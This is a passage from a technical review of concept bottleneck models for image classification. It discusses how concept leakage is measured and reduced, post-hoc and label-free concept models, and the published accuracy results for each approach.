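Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade, which is how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage, which is how far the cancer has spread. The two tend to rise together, but doctors define and use them separately. If the model's value for grade also encodes stage, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the model's information about stage. To measure this extra information across a whole model, they average each of their scores for it over all concepts or pairs of concepts.

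They tested the scores on three synthetic datasets, each in a version with weakly related concepts and one with strongly related concepts. They compared the scores with the accuracy a model loses to leakage when the user corrects every concept. To measure this loss, they trained a label predictor on the true concepts, then subtracted the tested model's accuracy on those same concepts from the predictor's accuracy.

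Ordinary accuracy figures can completely hide this drop. On one dataset of coloured 3D shapes, two models had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy. After full correction, the model trained with more weight on the concept loss kept its task accuracy, while the other model's fell by 67 percentage points.

Across the six versions, the correlation between CTL and the loss ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, and the weakest result was just short of significance (*p* = 0.059). For ICL, the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.86, with two results short of significance. For an older measure, the oracle impurity score, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.82. CTL correlated more strongly with the loss than the older measure did on all six versions, but ICL did so on only three. The scores thus predict behaviour under intervention fairly well on small artificial problems where the true concepts are known exactly.

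Parisini and colleagues argue that if corrections make an ordinary CBM worse, it has certainly leaked, but that good results after correction don't prove that it hasn't. The single-concept knee experiment fits this pattern.

### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used the two scores to compare possible causes of leakage, including weak training on the concepts. Raising the weight λ on the concept loss reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum that depended on the type of model. Above a λ of about 10, the models learned the task poorly or began to leak more.

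Leakage also depends on the form of the concept score. A concept's true value is often just yes or no, but a probability can carry much more information, and an unbounded raw score can carry even more. Models that passed on raw scores had a higher minimum level of leakage than models that passed on probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less.

When the concept list is incomplete, a model can improve its predictions by encoding extra information in the concept layer, which is called leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts, the best accuracy obtainable from the true concepts fell from 100% to between 66% and 79%, and leakage increased in eight of the nine groups of models they trained. At high λ, the extra leakage was mainly between concepts.

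A label predictor that is too simple for the task had a similar effect. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a linear layer can't express, training can encode that combination in the concept scores. Leakage rose in seven of nine groups when the researchers gave linear label predictors a nonlinear task, and a high λ generally did not offset the increase. A simpler label predictor is easier to read, but it may shift more of the computation into concept scores that only look readable.

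### Penalising leakage during training

Designers can address the last of these causes with a more flexible label predictor, and they can also penalise leakage itself. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues did both in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). They built their model, f-CBM, on a CLIP backbone and tested it mainly on sorting news articles with photographs into sport, music, food and technology. Its 195 concepts include "athletic performance" and "championships".

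The first change is a loss term based on CTL. Moreau and colleagues estimate the mutual information with smooth curves instead of counts, so that training can adjust the concept scores to reduce this loss. They also square the difference between the two amounts of information instead of setting negative values to zero, so the loss penalizes scores that carry either less or more information about the answer than the true concepts do.

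The second change is a more flexible label predictor, a single layer of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. It has a learned curve for each concept and answer, instead of the single weight a linear layer would have, and it adds up the heights of the curves for each answer. A reader can plot the curve linking "championships" to "sport" and see, for example, that the concept's contribution levels off once its score is high.

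Moreau and colleagues measured the effect of each change on the news data. The flexible label predictor cut the error in the concept scores by about half, from 0.220 to 0.107, and lowered CTL from 0.208 to 0.145, while accuracy stayed at about 98%. The leakage term lowered CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy went from 98.18% to 97.97%. It also reduced leakage between concepts, which it doesn't target directly. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" differed systematically between articles on food, music and technology, where the concept should hardly matter. By the end, the three sets of scores nearly overlapped.

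In an intervention test on the same data, f-CBM was the only one of four models whose accuracy kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts. The accuracy of an independent model rose at first and then fell slightly.

The results on 15 bird species are more mixed. With the larger of two CLIP backbones, f-CBM was 13 points more accurate than the independent model (85.3% versus 72.3%), but it leaked more (a CTL of 0.045 versus 0.025). It was still about ten points less accurate than a fine-tuned CLIP without a bottleneck (95.8%).

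The concept labels in these experiments also limit what we can conclude from a low CTL. Moreau and colleagues mostly used surrogate labels, which they computed from the similarity between the concept's name and the text or image. CTL treats these labels as correct, so if the surrogate label for "championships" already contains hints about the article's category that have nothing to do with championships, the concept's score can contain the same hints without raising CTL.

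### The case for allowing some leakage

When a model's concept list is incomplete, removing leakage also removes information the model needs. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete lists the norm and therefore argues that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

Part of the evidence comes from concept embedding models (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga helped to develop in 2022. A CEM represents each concept with a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. For each image and concept, it computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", then passes the label predictor an average of the two, weighted by the predicted probability that the concept is present. When a user marks the concept as present, the label predictor receives the "present" vector alone. The network computed that vector from this particular image, so any extra information in it still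 reaches the label predictor after the correction.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) leak heavily. In tests on MPI3D by Almudévar and colleagues, a CEM's concept layer held more information about the missing attribute than a standard network's did (43.2 against 35.0). Yet correcting a CEM's concepts usually improves its answers. Parisini and colleagues conclude from this that good behaviour under intervention is weak evidence of whether a CEM is interpretable. In 2025 they called CEMs uninterpretable at any setting, but in the abstract of the version published in 2026 they more mildly describe concepts-task leakage as present in CEMs "by design".

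Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information *r* must supply what the concepts lack, which means *I*(*y*; *r* | *c*) ≈ *I*(*y*; *x* | *c*). The information about each concept must also be in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. The woodpecker model fails the second condition because it uses the same number to encode the concept and a hint about the species, so a correction erases both.

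To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that sets every concept to its true value during training and penalises wrong answers under those conditions:

*L*ᵢₙₜ = average of *L*(*h*(*ĉ* with every concept set to *c*), *y*)

A model can do well on this term only if it keeps its extra information where corrections don't destroy it, and if its label predictor uses the corrected concepts. The term directly encourages the first condition. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes, but does not prove, that the second follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

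The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had a side channel of 500 additional unnamed activations. With the new loss term, it classified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for an independent CBM without the extra activations. Its concept scores were about as accurate (an average AUC of 93.65%, compared with 93.90%), and it gained more from corrections.

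Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the label predictors. For each species, the five activations with the largest weights in the leaky model trained with the new loss term included, on average, 4.31 of the five most important concepts in the independent model. Without that term, the average was 2.01. Two independent models from different training runs shared 4.45. On this measure, the leaky model trained with the new term uses its concepts much as the independent model does.

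However, the comparison covers only the five largest weights. It leaves out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed activations, which can be large even if each weight is small. The named scores are no better than the independent model's, so the extra 26 points of accuracy must come mostly from those activations. A reader who checks the 22 concepts cannot see what decided these cases. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but replies that a CBM without leakage explains no more and is far less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the worry that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, on the grounds that all neural networks have this problem.

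The disagreement is partly about where the extra information should go. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar separation for future work, with one extra unit for whatever the concepts miss, so that the named units represent only their concepts. Readers of such a model would at least know that part of the answer is unexplained, whereas in the woodpecker model the same information is hidden in the score for spotted wings.

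### Tests where the true rule is known

On real data, researchers rarely know which concepts decide the answer, so they can't easily tell whether leakage makes up for a missing concept. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of two types of robot, "Glorps" and "Drents", using a rule they wrote. One feature in the rule is whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat.

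In one experiment, the concept list named six specific foot shapes from the training data but had no concept for pointy or flat feet in general. In the test data, 40% of the robots had feet of other shapes. With every concept corrected, an ordinary CBM correctly classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest. A standard network's overall accuracy was 88%. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried a CEM and two other designs that let information bypass the listed concepts. None of these three beat the standard network, even with perfect corrections.

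The CEM's vectors contained the missing information, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could not use well. A probe trained on the vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet identified whether those feet were pointy with 99% accuracy, while a probe trained on robots with familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. This weakens the case for using leakage to make up for missing concepts, at least when the inputs include things that were absent from the training data.

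A second experiment used concepts that language and vision models had chosen or labelled. With one such list, an ordinary CBM's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after the researchers corrected all the concepts it was uncertain about. Skirzyński and colleagues then rounded the model's own scores to 0 or 1 instead of correcting them. For the woodpeckers, this would turn both 0.62 and 0.58 into 1. Rounding didn't change which concepts the model predicted were present, yet accuracy dropped by a similar amount, because the model had been relying on the exact values of its scores.

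The CEM stayed at 84.8% on the same list, with or without corrections. The researchers corrected a robot's concepts only when doing so was likely enough to change the answer, which was the case for about 5% of robots with the CEM. For the other 95%, the answer hardly depended on the concepts, so the unchanged score doesn't show that the CEM is free of leakage.

A low CTL can be misleading because the formula compares concept scores with concept labels without accounting for whether the label predictor uses the scores. If a model's concept scores are pure noise and its answers come entirely through a side channel, *I*(*ĉ*ⱼ; *y*) is zero, the difference in the formula is zero or negative, and the CTL is zero. To rule this out, a designer also has to change the concept scores and check that the answers change with them.

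## Post-hoc models: adding concepts to a network that is already trained

Koh and colleagues' training schemes need a concept label for every training image. A hospital with an accurate skin-cancer classifier may not have those labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou designed the post-hoc CBM for such cases. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, they use a small set of example images to look for concepts in the frozen backbone's activations.

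### A direction for each concept

The technique for finding the concepts is older. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) run photographs of, say, striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped".

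A random set of images also produces a concept activation vector (CAV), so obtaining one does not show that the concept matters to the network. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random photographs each time, and keep a concept only if its measured effect on the network is consistent. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" failed this check, although it had looked important for recognising zebras.

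Yuksekgonul and colleagues found each direction from 50 images that show the concept and 50 that don't. For everyday photographs, they used 170 concepts from Broden, an image collection annotated with objects, settings, textures and qualities such as blurriness. For skin lesions, they used eight concepts from a separate dermatology dataset, Derm7pt. Only the bird concepts came from the task's own training images. Using concepts from another dataset assumes that a concept has the same direction in both datasets, and Schmalwasser and colleagues showed in 2026 that this assumption can fail without any sign in the model's accuracy.

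If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, designers don't need example images. CLIP's text encoder turns the word "stripes" into a vector in the same space as the images, and that vector serves as the concept's direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of relations such as "a cat has whiskers", and got 527 concepts for one task with 100 classes. They warn that CLIP handles words like "red" and "thorns" better than specialist terms like "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

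### From directions to an answer

Write *v*ⱼ for the direction of concept *j*. The concept score is the projection of the activations onto that direction:

*ĉ*ⱼ = (*a* · *v*ⱼ) / ‖*v*ⱼ‖²

The directions then stay fixed, and only the label predictor *h* learns. It is linear, and its training minimises

average of *L*(*h*(*ĉ*), *y*) + (ρ / *km*) · (α · Σ|*w*| + (1 − α) · Σ*w*²)

where *w* runs over the weights, *k* is the number of concepts, *m* is the number of classes, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.99, nearly all the penalty falls on the absolute sizes of the weights. This pushes many of them to exactly zero and leaves the reader fewer to check.

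In an invented example, a backbone has three activations, the direction for "stripes" is (1, 1, 0), and the direction for "grass" is (0, 1, 2). A photograph produces the activations (3, 1, 2). Its stripes score is (3 + 1 + 0) / 2 = 2, and its grass score is (0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 1. If the predictor for "zebra" has a weight of 2 on stripes, a weight of 1 on grass and a constant of −4, the total is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.73.

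A second photograph, with activations (5, −1, 3), gets the same two scores, and therefore the same answer. The two photographs' activations differ only along (2, −2, 1), which is at right angles to both concept directions, and the concept layer discards any such difference. A real backbone has hundreds of activations or more, so a short concept list can discard a lot of information.

### Accuracy against the original network

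Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. COCO-Stuff is derived from COCO, and the task is to detect 20 objects that often appear alongside the same things, such as wine glasses on dining tables. HAM10000 and ISIC contain images of skin lesions to classify as benign or malignant. The figures are accuracy for the CIFAR and bird datasets, average precision for COCO-Stuff, and AUC for the skin lesion datasets. The last column is for a hybrid version with a side channel.

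| Dataset | Original model | Post-hoc CBM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" describes the post-hoc CBM's performance as comparable to the original network's on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That is generous for CIFAR-10, where the post-hoc CBM lost 11 points, and for ISIC, where it lost 8.5. The HAM10000 result is more impressive, since a model using eight concepts almost matched the full network. Using concepts from CLIP's text encoder narrowed the gap on the CIFAR datasets, raising accuracy to 0.833 on CIFAR-10 and 0.600 on CIFAR-100.

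On the bird images, an ordinary CBM on the same frozen backbone needed about 20 times as many concept labels as the post-hoc CBM to reach similar accuracy. It reached 62.9% when every training image had all 112 concept labels.

The "original model" was a complete, existing classifier for only two datasets, the bird dataset and HAM10000. For the other four, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a new linear layer on the backbone's activations and used that as the baseline. The comparison fairly tests how much accuracy a model loses by using concepts, but on those four datasets there was no earlier classifier whose decisions the concepts could explain.

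### Removing a misleading concept

An intervention corrects one concept in one image, but if the label predictor is linear, a user can also change a weight, which affects every image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried changing weights on MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs of an object by what else appears in them. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, while the test photographs showed tables with cats. The post-hoc CBM learned to treat "dog" as evidence for "table".

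They compared two edits. The first sets the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero. The second also scales up the remaining positive weights for "table", so that removing a large weight doesn't lower the class's score relative to the others. Across ten scenarios, the first edit raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and the second raised it to 75.0%. Retraining the label predictor on images from the test setting gave 85.9%. The second edit achieved almost half of that gain without any new images, though the researchers had to know which concept was misleading.

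In a user study, 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, chose which concepts to delete. In each of nine scenarios, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They didn't see the model's accuracy until the end. On average they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds, and accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%, while a search that used the test answers to choose the best deletions reached 74.0%. Every volunteer improved average accuracy over the nine scenarios, but only eight improved it in all nine.

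Later results make deletion look less dependable. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six users to remove misleading concepts from post-hoc CBMs, this time for all classes at once and without rescaling. They measured accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds photographed on land. Removal alone lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9% on a bird dataset and from 84.5% to 73.9% on MetaShift, though results varied widely between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that these models, which had only 10 to 30 concepts, relied so heavily on the background that little useful information remained without it.

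Retraining the label predictor on the same biased images didn't solve the problem, because the new predictor relied on substitutes for the deleted concepts. "Bamboo", for example, became one of the main concepts for land birds. Enouen and Galhotra got better results by using the deleted concepts' scores to find training images that broke the misleading pattern, and giving those images more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose to 55.6% on the birds and 87.3% on MetaShift. Users' choices of what to delete helped in both studies, but in the second they helped only after retraining that used them.

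### The hybrid model

The hybrid adds the output of a side channel, *r*, to that of the label predictor:

*ŷ* = *h*(*ĉ*) + *r*(*a*)

They train *h* first, freeze it, and then train the linear function *r* to correct its errors. Training *r* therefore doesn't change the concept weights, and a user can drop *r* to see what the concepts alone would predict. The hybrid came within about two points of the original model on every dataset.

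We can learn little about the concepts from that recovery, as the zebra example shows. Suppose the network's original last layer gives the three activations the weights (−1, 2, 1), with no constant. Its totals for the two photographs are 1 and −4, so it classifies only the first as a zebra. In terms of the activations, the concept part has the weights (1, 1.2, 0.4) and a constant of −4. If *r* learns the weights (−2, 0.8, 0.6) and a constant of 4, the two parts add up to exactly the original last layer. A suitable *r* exists for any concept weights, even absurd ones, because *r* can subtract whatever the concept part contributes.

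Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked how *r* behaved on the CIFAR datasets. It mostly changed answers when the concept part had low confidence, and the changes corrected mistakes. This is some reassurance about the answers that stayed the same. But adding *r* raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52% to 68%, so it corrected the answer for at least 16 of every 100 images. For those images, the concept weights explain an answer that the hybrid didn't output.

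Editing also works less well if the side channel can carry the deleted information. In the ten MetaShift scenarios, deleting and rescaling gained 5.8 points for the hybrid and 9.3 for the plain version, although the gains in the user study were about equal. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such bypasses as a route for leakage, since the activations can carry information about both the concepts and the answer.

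### How much of the answer bypasses the concepts

A designer can measure a model's dependence on its side channel by switching the channel off. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace its output with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same:

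SIS = share of inputs with *ŷ* = *ȳ*

Here *ȳ* is the answer with the side channel switched off. If 840 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the SIS is 0.84. Debot and Marra include the hybrid post-hoc CBM in their framework but tested other designs. If we switch off the hybrid model's side channel by dropping *r*, the CIFAR-100 accuracies imply an SIS of at most 0.84.

The completeness score, an older metric, measures how much information the side channel adds to the concepts. Debot and Marra point out that this score can be perfect even when the concept weights explain nothing. This can happen if the side channel contains only information that is already in the concepts, in a form nobody can read, and the label predictor uses it for every answer.

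They tested five designs on two tasks. One was to predict whether a person in a photograph is male, young or attractive from other facial attributes, which don't fully determine the answer. The other was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits themselves as the concepts, which fully determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels in both tasks, even when the label predictor could have computed the sum from the digits.

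To fix this, they add a loss term, β · *D*(*ŷ*, *ȳ*), where *D* measures the distance between the predicted probabilities with and without the side channel. Raising β makes the model depend more on its concepts. For a linear label predictor on the face data, accuracy hardly changed (84.75% with the term and 84.94% without), but the largest weights for "young" moved from unnamed activations to concepts such as grey hair. Models trained with the term also responded better to corrections.

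*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler method: it randomly switches off the whole side channel during training, so the label predictor must learn to work without it. When Debot and Marra tried a version of this on the face data, it raised the SIS less than their own loss term did, and only as far as it could without reducing accuracy.

The loss term can't help if the label predictor is too simple for the task, a mismatch that also causes leakage. For example, no weighted sum of two concepts can express the rule "exactly one is present", so a linear model needs a side channel to supply the combinations "first without second" and "second without first". On the digit task, the accurate linear models depended almost entirely on the side channel, and the ones that didn't depend on it were inaccurate. A designer may have to give up an easily readable predictor to get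 one that uses only the concepts. Removing the side channel can do even more harm in text generators. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports keeping one because removing it sharply reduced the model's abilities.

A high SIS doesn't rule out leakage in the concept scores themselves. Debot and Marra guarded against that separately by rounding every score to yes or no and keeping the task loss from changing the concepts.

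### A new classifier or an explanation of the old one

The post-hoc CBM is trained to match the true labels *y*, not the original network's predictions. Its weights therefore describe how a new classifier makes predictions.

In the zebra example, the new classifier gives stripes twice the weight of grass. To test the original last layer, we can move the activations a step of length 1 along each concept direction and measure the change in its total. The step towards "stripes" adds 0.71, and the step towards "grass" adds 1.79. For the new classifier, the same steps add 1.56 and 0.89. Both classify the first photograph as a zebra, but the old one responds more to grass and the new one more to stripes. A reader who used the new weights to explain the old network would miss its dependence on the background.

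Kim and colleagues developed CAVs for this kind of test on the original network. They leave its last layers in place and compute

*S*ⱼ(*x*) = ∇*h*ₒ(*a*) · *v*ⱼ / ‖*v*ⱼ‖

where *h*ₒ is the original network's path from the activations to the total for one class. The gradient ∇*h*ₒ(*a*) records how fast that total changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S*ⱼ is positive.

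To check the score, TCAV's developers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, each with the object's name, sometimes the wrong one, written on it. They then removed these captions to measure how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores for the taxi and cucumber classes closely matched the results. In a network that grades eye disease, the scores showed that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease also counted towards "mild", and the network did often confuse the two grades. TCAV doesn't produce a classifier that a user can edit, but it describes the network that the hospital already uses.

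Another option is to fit the concept model to the trained network's predictions. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) extract each concept from the layer that represents it best, then train a decision tree or a linear classifier to predict the network's output from those concepts. On simple drawings where an object's shape and size determined the class, these models agreed with the original networks on at least 99% of images.

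The copy agreed with the original network on 74.4% of the bird photographs, less than the 77.5% for an ordinary CBM from Koh and colleagues that had never been fitted to that network. Much of the CBM's agreement comes from both models being right. The network was 82.7% accurate and the CBM 75.7%, so both had to be right on at least 58% of the photographs. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the network used information outside the concept list, which no choice of weights on those concepts can capture.

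Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a CBM should not be called an explanation of an existing classifier if CLIP supplied its concept labels. In their view, using CLIP's labels is close to replacing the classifier with one based on CLIP, and retraining on the true labels changes how the classifier decides. They instead train a small network to map the old classifier's activations into a text encoder's space, aiming to make an image's similarity to each class name reproduce the old classifier's probabilities. Across 40 classifiers, this step lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on average. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.8% after this step, and to 73.9% once its predictions had to pass through the concepts.

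The results of Sammani and colleagues don't establish their claim that the method preserves the original reasoning. The weight between a concept and a class is the text encoder's measure of how similar their names are. With the same encoder and names, "desert" therefore has the same weight for "scorpion" whichever of the 40 classifiers the method is applied to. Only the concept scores can reflect differences between the networks, and similar accuracy doesn't show that those scores affected the original decisions.

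*Explain via Any Concept* (2024) stays closer to the classifier's own weights by rebuilding its trained last layer as a weighted sum of concept vectors. For the zebra network, the closest match to (−1, 2, 1) is 0.11 times the stripes direction plus 0.78 times the grass direction. This shows the dependence on grass, which was not visible in the newly trained predictor. The remainder, about (−1.1, 1.1, −0.6), is the part of the old decision that neither concept describes, and it is why the original network rejects the second photograph.

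## Concept labels written by language and vision models

Building a post-hoc CBM still requires someone to choose the concepts and, unless the backbone is CLIP, to provide about a hundred example photographs for each one. *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) automates both steps. A language model writes the concept list, and CLIP scores the training images against it. Label-Free CBM works with any backbone. "Label-free" means only that no person labels the concepts, since CLIP's scores are used as labels instead.

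Choosing concepts and detecting them are separate tasks, and improving one doesn't correct errors in the other. The list of concepts may omit the property that distinguishes two bird species, or include one that no photograph could show. Even with a good list, the detector may mark a bird's grey crown as red.

### From class names to a concept list

For every class, Oikarinen and colleagues give three prompts to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They ask for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt includes two examples of a good answer, which are the same for every dataset. Because GPT-3's answers vary, the researchers run each prompt twice and pool the results.

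The second request is meant to add concepts that describe an object's surroundings. The list for CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, includes "a road" and "a gas station". A model built on this list may recognise a car partly by the road, though a reader can see when this happens.

The pooled list also contains duplicates and class names, so Oikarinen and colleagues apply five filters. They measure similarity between phrases with two text encoders, one of them CLIP's. In one run, GPT-3 produced 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, and the filters reduced them to 142:

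| What the filter deletes | Number deleted | Examples | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases longer than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Phrases too similar to a class name (above 0.85) | 10 | "a car", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Phrases too similar to another concept (above 0.9) | 10 | "4 wheels", a duplicate of "four wheels" | 154 |
| Concepts with low CLIP scores even on their five best images | 7 | "passengers", "windows all around" | 147 |
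| Concepts that the trained concept layer reproduces poorly | 5 | "a wheel", "a bed" | 142 |

### Matching CLIP's scores

CLIP's score for an image and a concept is the dot product of their two vectors. Let *p*ⱼ be the list of CLIP's scores for concept *j* across all the training images, and *q*ⱼ the list of the concept layer's own scores for the same images. The backbone stays frozen, and training adjusts the weights of a linear concept layer so that the images with the highest scores in *q*ⱼ are also those with the highest scores in *p*ⱼ:

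*L* = −Σⱼ (*q̄*ⱼ³ · *p̄*ⱼ³) / (‖*q̄*ⱼ³‖ ‖*p̄*ⱼ³‖)

The bars mean that each list is rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cube applies to every number in it. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, so it lies between −1 and 1. After cubing, an image one standard deviation above the average has the value 1, and an image three standard deviations above has the value 27. The similarity therefore depends mostly on the images that fit the phrase best, and differences between the concept layer and CLIP on borderline images lower it only slightly. If a concept's similarity stays below 0.45 on validation images, the last filter deletes the concept.

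Before training the label predictor, Oikarinen and colleagues rescale the concept scores in the same way. A score of 0 then means that an image fits the phrase about as well as the average training image does. Their explanations show a negative score as "NOT" followed by the concept, but a below-average score doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

The label predictor is linear and is trained on the true class labels with the same kind of penalty as the post-hoc CBM. The penalty's strength is set so that each class keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights.

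For the class "automobile", the largest weights in the finished CIFAR-10 model belong to "four wheels" and "a steering wheel". Without the filters, the three largest belong to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" has a small positive weight. The top three concepts only restate the class, so the explanation is circular, but the unfiltered model is slightly more accurate (86.56% against 86.26%). A designer who compared only accuracy would therefore have no reason to use the filters, even though they improve the explanation.

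The "steering wheel" weight looks sensible, but CLIP may not be reliably detecting steering wheels. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and a steering wheel is hard to make out in most of them. CLIP learned from images paired with whole captions, so its score for the phrase may partly measure how much a picture looks like a car.

### Results of Label-Free CBM

Label-Free CBM was the first CBM to scale to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and it used about 4,500 concepts. Places365 is a dataset of scenes in 365 classes. The table compares Label-Free CBM's accuracy with the accuracies of a standard model on the same backbone and a version of that model with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class in its last layer.

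| Dataset | Standard model | Standard model, few weights | Label-Free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| Birds (CUB) | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

On Places365, nearly all the loss in accuracy comes from limiting the number of weights. Without that limit, Label-Free CBM reaches 48.25% accuracy on Places365 and 74.09% on ImageNet, but its explanations become almost useless. In one example, the ten largest contributions account for almost none of the decision.

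To check the concept names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten highest-scoring images for each ImageNet concept and asked whether the name described them. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for units of the original network that an automatic method had named. Four of the researchers rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from, and gave lower averages of 3.66 for the concepts and 3.30 for the original network's units. Both tests used only the images on which a concept scores highest, which the cubed objective also weights most heavily, so they don't measure how reliable the score is on an ordinary photograph.

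### Checking that a concept is visible

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced CLIP's similarity scores with an object detector, Grounding DINO. The detector takes an image and a list of phrases, draws a box around each region that matches a phrase, and gives each box a confidence value.

The concept list comes from a language model, as in Label-Free CBM. For each training image, Srivastava and colleagues give the detector the concepts listed for that image's class. They keep the boxes with confidence above 0.15, then label a concept 1 if it has a box and 0 if it doesn't. They remove concepts that get no box in any image. They train the concept layer to predict these labels, and a linear predictor with few weights to predict the classes. Some of the training images are crops of a single box, labelled with that box's concept alone. Cropping made almost no difference to accuracy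 on birds (75.83% with a fifth of the images cropped, 75.73% with none).

This procedure should remove many concepts that aren't visible in images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* found "a loud, harsh cry" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in the filtered bird list of Label-Free CBM, and neither has a region to put a box around. The detector can also give two photographs of one species different labels, for example when a branch hides the belly in one of them, which the majority vote that Koh and colleagues used on the bird labels couldn't do. In a comparison of explanations for 200 images, crowd workers modestly preferred VLG-CBM to Label-Free CBM, with an average rating of 3.33 on a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 a strong preference for VLG-CBM.

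The detector still produces false detections. When Srivastava and colleagues checked it against the human bird labels, its average precision was 0.72 and its average recall was 0.97, so it missed few concepts, but more than a quarter of its positive labels were wrong. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.20 lowered recall to 0.87 without improving precision. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 for the same detector and dataset, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

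A less obvious error comes from checking each image only for the concepts listed for its class. If "short pointed beak" is listed for one sparrow species but not for another with the same beak, every photograph of the second species gets the label 0 for that concept, however clearly it shows the beak. To match these labels, the concept layer has to distinguish the two species by some other feature and lower its "beak" score for the second. The concept labels therefore contain information about the class, much as they did with the majority vote.

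*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different detector, OWLv2, but also queries only the concepts of the image's class and marks the rest as absent. De Santis and colleagues, who take their concepts from the backbone's own features, avoid wrongly marking unchecked concepts as absent by recording them as "not annotated". They ask a multimodal language model about each concept in at most 1,000 images, because labelling the whole dataset would take too much computation.

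### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

To isolate failures caused by the choice of concepts, researchers can change the concept list and keep the same detector. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3 as the source of concepts with ConceptNet, the database that supplied words for some post-hoc CBMs. Accuracy on bird classification fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because ConceptNet has no useful information on names such as "Groove billed Ani". On the other four datasets, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

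*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* used human-written concept lists throughout, so it could test the detector separately from the choice of concepts. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, CLIP's labels had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30, even though the concepts were as simple as colour and shape. A Label-Free CBM built on CLIP's scores still performed well on the task, so a model can be accurate even when its concept labels are poor.

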